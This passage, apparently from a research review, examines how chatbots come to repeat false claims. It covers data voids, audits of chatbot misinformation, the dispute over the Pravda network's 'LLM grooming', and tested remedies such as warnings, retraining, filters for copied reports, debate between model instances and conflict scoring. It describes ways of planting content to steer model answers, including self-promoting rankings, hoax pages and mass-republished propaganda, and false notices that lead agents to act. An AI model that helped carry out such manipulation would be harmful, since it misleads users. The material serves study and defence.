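Businesses use the same method to promote themselves. Germain mentions a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

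### Data voids

There were no genuine pages on the subject of either hoax, so the hoaxes didn't have to outnumber any. A data void is a question on which few reliable pages exist, so a few poor ones fill the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, before chatbots could search the web. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page could easily dominate the results.

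A model has little defence against a false document in a data void, because it has no firmly memorised information on the topic and no other document to compare with the false one.

A careful reader, though, would notice that no other site covers the contest. Suppose a real national championship gets coverage on another site 90% of the time, while an invented one gets none 95% of the time. Finding no other page after a thorough search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. If Germain's page has a ratio of 3 in favour of the contest being real, the combined ratio is about 0.32, so the reader should think the contest less likely to be real than before she saw the page.

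This reasoning works only for events that would attract coverage if they were real. A village library's new opening hours may appear on only one page, so a chatbot that rejected every claim with a single source could not answer questions about them.

Data voids also affect shopping. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The problem was worst for small brands, perhaps because few genuine pages compete with the fake ones. Famous brands probably attract more imitators, though, so popularity must give them fairly strong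 protection.

### More answers and more false answers

NewsGuard, an American company, has run the longest series of audits. It rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a database of false claims, and sells this data to businesses, including for training and restricting AI models. It therefore benefits commercially when people worry about chatbots repeating falsehoods, which is a reason to examine its methods closely but not to assume its results are wrong.

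NewsGuard takes false claims from its database and puts each one to the chatbots in three ways. The first prompt is a neutral question about whether the claim is true. The second is a request for details that assumes the claim is true. The third imitates someone who wants to spread the claim, such as by requesting an article that promotes it. A chatbot that complies with the third prompt has not necessarily accepted the claim, because it may just be following instructions. NewsGuard's monthly rate appears to pool the results from all three prompts.

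According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, compared with 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
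| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard reported in its headline that the failure rate had doubled, but the chatbots also rebutted more claims than before. They had stopped declining to answer, and false answers made up a little over half of the resulting increase in answers, with correct answers making up the rest. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a much smaller increase than the doubling in the headline. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

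NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that had once cited their training cutoff began to answer from whatever a search returned, including unreliable sites. This explanation is plausible, but the models and the claims in the news also changed during the year. An audit of the same chatbots on the same day, with search on and off, would give a much better estimate of the effect of search.

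### Chatbots against search engines

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots' false-claim rates with the results of an ordinary search, which makes the rates easier to interpret. They used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. One story blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic monastery that Russia had hit, and the leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

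They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR counted an answer as a rebuttal only if it began by correcting the falsehood, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots rebutted the stories in about three quarters of their answers, and all six corrected the falsehood in the question about the monastery.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's rebutted most of the stories, DuckDuckGo's rebutted a smaller share, and Microsoft Bing's rebutted only a minority. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on few cases.

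For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though the test is lenient towards search engines. A page with one accurate link among several false ones passes, although a user might click on a false one. AI summaries failed more often than search engines, but might not do so under a stricter test.

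NPR classed partly correct answers as failures in its main results, and Google objected that many of them gave useful context. One of Meta AI's answers shows why such answers are hard to classify. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so someone who read only the beginning would have been misinformed.

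Some answers traced a claim to its source. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Smaller models failed to make this judgement in the experiments with copied news reports. However, one good answer does not show that ChatGPT does this reliably.

Poor sources may still have caused some of the failures. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones. These sites may have misled it, or there may have been few other sources on the hardest questions. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

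### Before and after a fact check

When a news story breaks, false claims can circulate for hours or days before anyone checks them, leaving something like a data void. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article about it, then asked again afterwards. In August 2026 Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after.

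Chatbots often corrected their answers after Full Fact published a fact check. Several models had identified a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as genuine, and all of them gave correct answers after the article appeared. Grok cited Full Fact when it corrected its answer about a fake image of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model did the same for a false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But some errors persisted. Two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, even though another Gemini model and Grok had used the fact check to correct the same mistake.

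These corrections suggest that a single good page can fill a void, but the test had no control group. Coverage by other outlets or chance variation in the chatbots' answers could also explain the corrections. After the fact check about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok dropped a false quotation but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with NewsGuard's. Most of the errors are also of a different kind. Of the 33 from before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos, and a model can misidentify a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv without having read any false text. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer APIs instead of the products most people use, and Google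 added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the chatbot consistently rebutted them, but it did this after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online.

### The same claims in English and Mandarin

If chatbots depend on the pages they find, their accuracy should vary with the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026) tested this for NewsGuard in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* by putting ten false pro-China claims to 11 chatbots in both languages. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated the claims in answer to neutral and leading questions, which the study reported separately from prompts that imitate a propagandist.

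| Target of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| All ten claims | 24% | 33% |

(The two Mandarin rates average 31.5%, so the reported total is slightly off.)

When asked in English about the petition against Taiwan's president, the assistant from the French company Mistral found no credible evidence that millions of people had signed it. When asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. The Mandarin answers also included nine citations of Chinese-language sites run by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, while the English answers never cited Sputnik.

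The subject of the claim mattered at least as much as the language. Even in English, chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan more than twice as often as claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local news from Taiwan, so the search results come from Chinese state media, which is consistent with a data void. But each group contained only five claims, so one or two unusually persuasive ones could have produced much of the difference.

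The results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, but each language had only 20 questions, so the rise was from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. The audit also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old by July 2026.

Training, as well as search, may contribute to the gap. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* that examined text about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training collection. Almost a quarter of that text overlapped substantially with the wording of state-coordinated media. A model trained on such text might favour the official version before it searches.

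DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the test, repeated false claims 30% of the time in English and 50% in Mandarin. A month later, NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time. These figures may not be comparable, because NewsGuard has previously counted a refusal to answer as a failure to debunk.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

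The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Researchers disagree about whether it has changed what chatbots say.

NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that the network exists largely to influence AI models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, quoted in NewsGuard's report (archived by the AI Incident Database). Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few readers makes more sense if the articles are meant for AI models. The network collects its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods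 AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of responses. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to the network in chatbots' answers, Wikipedia articles and the notes that X users attach to posts (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab, 2025). A link on Wikipedia could help a false story reach training data even if a developer excluded the Pravda sites themselves.

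Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a different conclusion. On 22 April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, giving each chatbot the same 13 prompts four times in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using the Pravda link to support the claim.

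They then looked at which prompts had produced the citations. Every prompt received 32 answers, which accounts for the numbers of responses in the table.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

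Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids rather than grooming, because the chatbots cited Pravda sites only for narrow claims on which mainstream media had published little or nothing. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would have cited these sites across all kinds of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure claims, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

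Despite the low average, the products differed widely. Almost all of the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which cited the network in nearly a third of its 104 responses. Gemini supported false claims most often, at 13.5%. Most answers that cited a Pravda site added some caution. But of the citing answers that did not endorse the claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda outlet more credibility than it deserves.

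Much of the gap between 33% and 5% could come from differences in test design, and neither figure is a rate for chatbots in general. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues did not, and its usual method includes leading prompts and requests to spread a claim.

We would expect to find the citations only in data voids whether or not anyone intended to influence chatbots, which weakens the argument from their pattern. A flood of false pages would affect answers first where few other pages compete with it, as happened in the laboratory experiments with planted documents. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But a network that publishes millions of articles on all kinds of subjects will fill some voids without aiming at them.

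The two explanations partly answer different questions. A data void explains why a chatbot ends up with a Pravda page, while grooming is a claim about why someone published it. Other writers combine the two. An article in Lawfare describes how propagandists exploit data voids by repeating a story across many fringe sites, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target such voids.

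The evidence shows only that the network's pages reach some chatbots through search, mainly on obscure claims. Nobody in this dispute has shown that the pages changed what a model learned in training. The tests also don't establish the network's purpose, which would be hard to infer from a count of citations.

Later retests do little to settle the matter. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). One claim was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* shows that the question about this ban had produced no Pravda citations even in April. By November, the claims had also been well known for months, at least among people who study disinformation,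 so reliable sources about them were probably no longer scarce.

### Separating memory from search

A false answer from a live chatbot can come from training, from a search or from both, and auditors can rarely tell which. The age of the claim sometimes helps, because a story that first appeared in July 2026 is unlikely to be in the training data of a chatbot tested that month. The 15 stories in NewsGuard's Pravda test went back as far as April 2022, so some of the chatbots' false answers could have come from training.

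Citations do not always show where a claim came from. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims had no citation and might have come from the model's memory or from a page that the summary did not list.

For the same reason, audits provide little evidence about the three tendencies. An auditor would need to know what the model had memorised before it searched to detect confirmation bias, and how many of the retrieved pages supported each answer to detect a majority effect. Companies don't usually publish either piece of information.

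The questions are also unrepresentative. Auditors choose claims known to be false and often phrase questions as if they were true, which helps to find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often users are misled. Google called the questions in NPR's test rare. NewsGuard and NPR scored only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would have got full marks without being any better at judging evidence. Chatbots do sometimes doubt too much. In Full Fact's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

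Publishing an audit can also change later results. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. A retest would find fewer false answers to those 30 questions, even if Bing handled all other false stories as before.

Full Fact has since tested leading models on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the central falsehood associated with the more sensitive subjects. But models repeatedly gave figures or policies that had since changed, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

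## Tests of remedies

A model that ignored all documents would resist false ones, but it couldn't learn new facts from correct ones, such as Spain's World Cup win. A test of a remedy therefore has to measure both how often a model accepts correct documents and how often it resists false ones. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) measures accuracy separately on questions with a correct document and questions with a false one. The first score could reach 100%, but the second can't exceed the model's accuracy without documents, because a false document can't help it answer a question it couldn't already answer.

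Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of questions. If it always follows its documents, it scores 100% when they are true and 0% when they are false. If it always ignores them, it scores 60% in both cases. Ignoring them is therefore better when half the documents are true (60% against 50% overall), but following them is better when 95% are true (95% against 60%). A remedy that does well on a test with many false documents can thus make a model less accurate in ordinary use.

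### Instructions and warnings

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Schuster and colleagues had found that models could favour a social media claim over a government source if the claim was repeated. They then instructed models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and disregard "simple repetition". Models favoured the more credible source more than before. The instruction helped more when both copies of a table came from one account than when they came from two, which is reasonable, since a second account might have its own evidence. But in most cases the models still did not return to the ranking of sources they had shown without repetition.

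Warnings can also make a model too suspicious. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on the notice, with simulated tools for sending money or messages. The table shows how often models carried out the requested action, with and without a short warning about misinformation.

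| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning prevented three quarters of Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions, but also nearly half of its useful ones. If one notice in ten were false, the warning would prevent about 2 harmful actions and about 37 useful ones per 100 notices. That trade-off might be worthwhile for large payments but not for calendar changes. Unrelated text of the same length made little difference, so the warning's content must have caused the change.

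Kanaan and colleagues found that asking models to rate credibility reduced harmful actions, which rose by 15 percentage points on average when the request was left out. But a low rating did not reliably stop the models from acting on a notice. Depending on the model, they acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower.

### Retraining against repetition

Schuster and colleagues also retrained Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to make repetition matter less. They kept the original model as a "teacher" and adjusted a copy of it, the "student". Each training example had two versions. In one version, a newspaper and a private individual gave conflicting values for a fact, in one table each. In the other, one of those tables appeared twice. The teacher saw only the version without repetition, and the student learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities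 on both:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the teacher gives the newspaper's value a probability of 60% and repeating the other table lowers the student's probability to 30%, D is 0.19. If the student's probability falls only to 55%, D is 0.005. Training thus pushes the student to answer as if the extra copy weren't there, while the term with weight 0.2 helps preserve the student's preferences between sources.

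The training used facts about 12 invented people, places and other things. The test used 361 others, with government and social media sources that had not appeared in training. When a government source contradicted a table without a source, the repetition effect fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, while the preference for the government source fell less, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the government source contradicted a social media account, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The retrained model was also prompted to consider credibility, so retraining alone may achieve less.

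The method doesn't require knowing which answer is right. It preserves whatever preferences the original model had, including bad ones, such as a preference for accounts with many followers. The task was also easy, because the copies were identical tables that a simple program could have deleted. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this and don't know whether the method would work on more realistic documents and tasks.

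### Contrastive decoding

Jin and colleagues changed how a model chooses its words, using a technique called contrastive decoding. A language model gives every possible next word a score before it chooses one. The simpler of their two versions runs the model with and without the documents, and subtracts part of the score that comes from memory alone:

adjusted score = score with documents − α × score without documents

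For example, suppose "Argentina" scores 5 with a report of the 2026 final and 6 without it, while "Spain" scores 4.5 with the report and 2 without. The model would normally answer "Argentina". With α = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2 for "Argentina" and 3.5 for "Spain", so the model gives the up-to-date answer.

The same subtraction would also make a model more likely to repeat a fabricated report, because it favours whatever the documents add. Jin and colleagues tested it only on questions where the model's memory was wrong, so the test could not reveal this drawback. Even on those questions, the benefit was small. Llama2-7B's recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer, rose from 43.6% to 45.7% on Natural Questions.

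Their other version deals with documents that contradict one another. They trained one copy of the model (the "expert") to give true answers and another (the "amateur") to give misleading ones, then subtracted part of the amateur's scores:

adjusted score = expert's score − β × amateur's score

Both copies receive the same documents, so a word to which mainly the amateur assigns a high probability becomes less likely to be chosen. In the test, Llama2-7B received ten documents per question, with as many misleading ones as true ones.

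| Method | Recall, Natural Questions | Recall, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 44.9% | 70.1% |
| Documents, no extra training | 42.6% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary documents | 55.5% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuning on conflicting documents | 69.8% | 81.8% |
| Contrastive decoding, β = 0.5 | 72.4% | 83.9% |

Training on conflicting documents produced most of the improvement. Contrastive decoding added only two or three points and requires running a second trained model alongside the first.

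The training examples came from Natural Questions, so the gain on TriviaQA shows that the skill carried over to other questions. It may not carry over to other kinds of falsehood, because ChatGPT wrote the misleading documents while the true ones came from Wikipedia. A model could have learned to tell these two styles apart without getting better at judging claims, in which case a hoax in another style might still mislead it.

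### Training a model to trust documents

The most direct way to help a model correct stale memories is to train it to prefer retrieved documents to its memory. In *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a standard set of 52,000 instructions plus about 7,400 generated examples. The examples taught it to put the user's statements above retrieved documents, and documents above memory. In some examples, the passages supported the correct answer to a question that several models had got wrong from memory.

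To test the remedy, researchers gave the model passages containing the right answers to questions it had answered wrongly without a document. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the model then answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with 41% for a version trained only on the standard instructions. On questions from school textbooks, the figures were 46% and 24%.

But the training was based on the assumption that the documents were right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that memory could be more reliable when the retrieved text is flawed. Their test could not measure the risk of relying on flawed documents, because its documents were always correct. Another result suggests that the model had become more likely to work from false premises. When users stated invented facts and asked questions that depended on them, its score for giving the answers that followed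 from those facts rose from 28 to 89 out of 100. This is useful for hypothetical questions but dangerous if the user believes the invented fact.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the other side of the trade-off, using 3,500 test questions based on pseudoscientific theories and common errors in seven fields, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contained a false rule and several worked examples that followed it, then a question whose textbook answer differed from the one the rule gave. The prompts included hints, such as that the rule was a personal theory, but never stated that it was false.

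Two earlier training methods that make models better at learning rules from examples in the prompt lowered the share of textbook answers by up to 14.95 percentage points. One of them, Symbol Tuning, replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that the model has to rely on the examples. Larger models showed a milder form of the same trade-off between learning from context and keeping to textbook knowledge. From the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 14 billion, the score on a general test of learning from context rose from 45% to 72%. Among answers that followed either the textbook or the false rule, the share that followed the textbook fell from 28% to 24%.

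Current commercial models also often followed the false rules. By the same measure, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the textbook answer 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because people who supply worked examples usually want the model to continue the pattern. A model that applies the rule may have misjudged what the user wanted rather than accepted the theory.

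The trade-off can be avoided. Li and colleagues trained models on pairs of prompts with the same final question and the same right answer. The worked examples followed a rule that applied to the question in only one prompt of each pair, so a model could not do well by always following the examples or always ignoring them. Averaged over four models, this training raised the score for learning from context by 5.84 points and the share of textbook answers by 9.20 points.

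Such training works only if something in the prompt or the model's memory distinguishes the two cases. The misleading prompts contained hints that their rules had no authority. A competent hoaxer leaves no such hints, and on an obscure subject the model has nothing in memory to check the claim against.

Kanaan and colleagues also trained models on both false and genuine notices, pairing 249 false ones with refusals and 249 genuine ones with the requested actions. After training, the two models carried out fewer harmful requests from real scams and fact-checked falsehoods that were not in the training data. But the protection was weaker when the models did not rate the message first, and in that case it also varied between training runs for Llama-3.1-8B.

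### One report from each group of copies

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and delete copied reports from its input, since copies add no evidence to the first report. Unlike a general warning, this should not make the model more suspicious of a claim that appears in only one report.

Metales and colleagues tested a filter for copied reports in their simulated news system, where a language model acting as judge decides which claims a second, smaller model should learn. Reports of 671 claims, 171 of them false, arrived over 30 days. Each lie had one original report and ten copies. With the filter on, a program grouped reports that it recognised as copies, and the judge saw only the earliest report in each group.

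The filter lowered the share of copied lies that the judges accepted. The drop was largest for phi4, from 0.57 to 0.33, and smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.75 to 0.65, because Gemini accepts most claims after a single report, so removing the other ten has little effect. The filter reduced the mean share of truths accepted by at most 4.2 percentage points.

Many lies still got through, partly because the filter has to catch every copy. The simulated program recognised each copy with a probability of 0.92, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. When it missed one, the judge saw what looked like two separate reports. An attacker can make a miss more likely by publishing more copies.

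Counting reports without a judge did worst. Accepting a claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the truths, since few true claims had that many reports. Requiring reports from two separate groups let in 57% of copied lies and 50% of truths, about the same as phi4 did when it saw every report, but it also let in every lie that spread in reworded copies. In this system, copying lies did harm mainly by making the judge more likely to accept them. Repetition during training mattered little, as the smaller model absorbed 86% of lies about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained on each claim once.

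### Recognising reworded copies

The text-matching program looks for shared runs of words, so it misses a story that a language model has reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore compared the names, dates, figures and quotations in two reports:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

If a later report contains ten such items and eight also appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The program treated any report with novelty below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewordings and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

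The researchers then repeated the learning test with the claims inserted into real news articles. The table gives the share of claims that two judges accepted when they saw all the reports and when they saw one from each group.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, copied | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
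| Lies, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies, from coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The figures for plain copies are too favourable, because the researchers had found those copies with the same text-matching program. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem. Llama 3.2's score on true claims fell 10 points because repetition had been making it accept truths as well as lies. The judges read only the claim and the outlet's name, and might respond differently to whole articles.

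The novelty test misses most articles in which a journalist has reworked a shared source. A reporter who works from a press release usually adds a local name, a figure or a comment, and the article then looks new even if its main claim came from the release. An attacker can imitate this by inventing details, which is why the share of accepted lies more than doubled in that row of the table. The test also does not account for what a report asserts, so it does not distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied".

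The filter also fails when sources coordinate. If two outlets agree on a lie and each writes its own article, neither article is a copy, so the judge receives both. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text to who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they make the same mistakes.

A system could also keep the copies and label them, which avoids deleting anything by mistake, but the effect of labels varies widely between judges. The note about a shared wire story had made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true and false claims alike. It did less harm when the model could answer "Unsure", because the model then gave that answer for every claim. A table listing each report's original source, with no instruction, lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of false claims from 100% to 49% but left phi4's almost unchanged (90% and 88%).

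### Debate between copies of a model

Filtering removes duplicates but doesn't resolve real disagreements between documents. MADAM-RAG, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced with the RAMDocs questions, gives each document to a separate instance of the same model, which answers from that document alone. Another instance, the aggregator, then combines the answers and explains its reasons. The others read this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The aim is for a true claim found in only one document to have an instance that argues for it, however many documents contradict it.

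The table compares debate with putting all the documents into one prompt. The FaithEval questions here have one right answer and some falsified evidence, the AmbigDocs questions have several right answers, and RAMDocs combines both difficulties. A response received credit only if it included every right answer and no false ones.

| Model | FaithEval, one prompt / debate | AmbigDocs, one prompt / debate | RAMDocs, one prompt / debate |
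|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 / 43.1 | 54.2 / 58.2 | 32.6 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 / 57.7 | 41.2 / 52.7 | 20.6 / 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 / 38.5 | 51.5 / 63.0 | 25.0 / 28.0 |

Debate improved every score, with the largest gain on FaithEval. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0 there without any documents. Its score fell when it read all the documents in one prompt, but rose above 31.0 with debate. The gains on RAMDocs were much smaller, and debate still lost accuracy as the researchers added more false documents.

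With five documents and three rounds, the method takes up to 18 model calls instead of one. The instances are also not independent, because they share the same parameters and therefore the same memorised errors. The procedure has no step for detecting copied documents. If ten documents were copies of the same hoax, ten instances would argue for it, and the aggregator would have to detect that they were all repeating one story.

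### Background on the publisher

A human fact-checker would also ask who published each page. Ge and colleagues tried three ways of giving models this information for their 611 disputed claims, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. They removed documents from poorly rated publishers, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score when ranking, or placed a description of the publisher beside each passage.

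| Use of publisher information, Llama 3.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Remove poorly rated publishers | 66.3 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 62.8 to 63.6 |
| Describe the publisher beside each passage | 68.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no description | 68.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with description | 68.3 |

On a score that gives true and false claims equal weight, Llama 3.1 improved slightly when given a description of the publisher. Step-by-step reasoning helped about as much, and adding the description to it made no difference. Mistral gained about two points from the descriptions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 gained no more than about three points in comparisons that change only the publisher information, although Ge and colleagues report a 10-point improvement.

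Ranking by credibility made the results worse, probably because the most reliable publisher often doesn't have the most relevant passage. Removing documents can also remove the false version of a story that a correction refers to. Using a language model to describe unrated publishers brought no clear benefit.

The information did not help people much either. Four researchers who checked 20 of the claims were right 49% of the time without the information and 50% with the expert ratings, and they often answered "unsure". The test was too small to detect a modest benefit.

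### Reporting the disagreement

Sometimes the best answer is that the sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure whether a model's answer acknowledges this. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each claim against every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims that are conflicted. The other averages, over all claims, the proportion

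contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose three pages name Spain as world champions and one names Argentina. The claim "Spain are the champions" is conflicted, with a proportion of 1/4, because one of the four pages contradicts it. If the model instead writes "Most pages name Spain, but one names Argentina", the claim is not conflicted, because every page supports part of it. Lower scores are therefore better, since they result from reporting the disagreement. On 2,293 test cases, the method identified whether a claim was conflicted with 93% accuracy.

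Three models wrote short reports from web pages that contradicted one another, and the table shows the share of conflicted claims. Telling models to acknowledge disagreement had little effect on these scores.

| Model | No guidance | Told to hedge | Detailed rules for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

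Part of this failure may be due to how it was measured. If a report states "Page A names Spain. Page B names Argentina", the method may split it into two claims and count both as conflicted, even though the report is balanced.

Showing a model the conflicts in its own answers worked better. Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with ten Google results for each question. They then gave the models a list of the conflicts and had them answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. An instruction to weigh the evidence carefully produced some of this gain by itself, and adding the feedback raised accuracy by a further 0.8 to 2.2 points. On questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

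The method treats all pages as equally reliable, so a few bad ones can make a settled fact look disputed. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after the feedback because several official-looking pages described chewing as illegal. Similarly, some chatbots presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Liu and colleagues tried having a model judge the pages' trustworthiness first, but this raised accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19% in the one model they tested.
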